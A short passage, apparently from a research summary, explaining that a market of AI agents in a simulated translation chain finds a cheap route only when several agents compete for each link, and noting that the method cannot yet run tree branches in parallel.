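These markets need competition to work. In a simulated translation chain, the agents found a 4-cent route from French to Korean through Spanish and English, but only when several agents competed for each link. With one agent per link, a buyer had no rivals and bid almost nothing, so the agents before it couldn't cover their costs and the whole chain went bankrupt. The method also handles one step at a time, so it can't yet run the branches of a tree in parallel.
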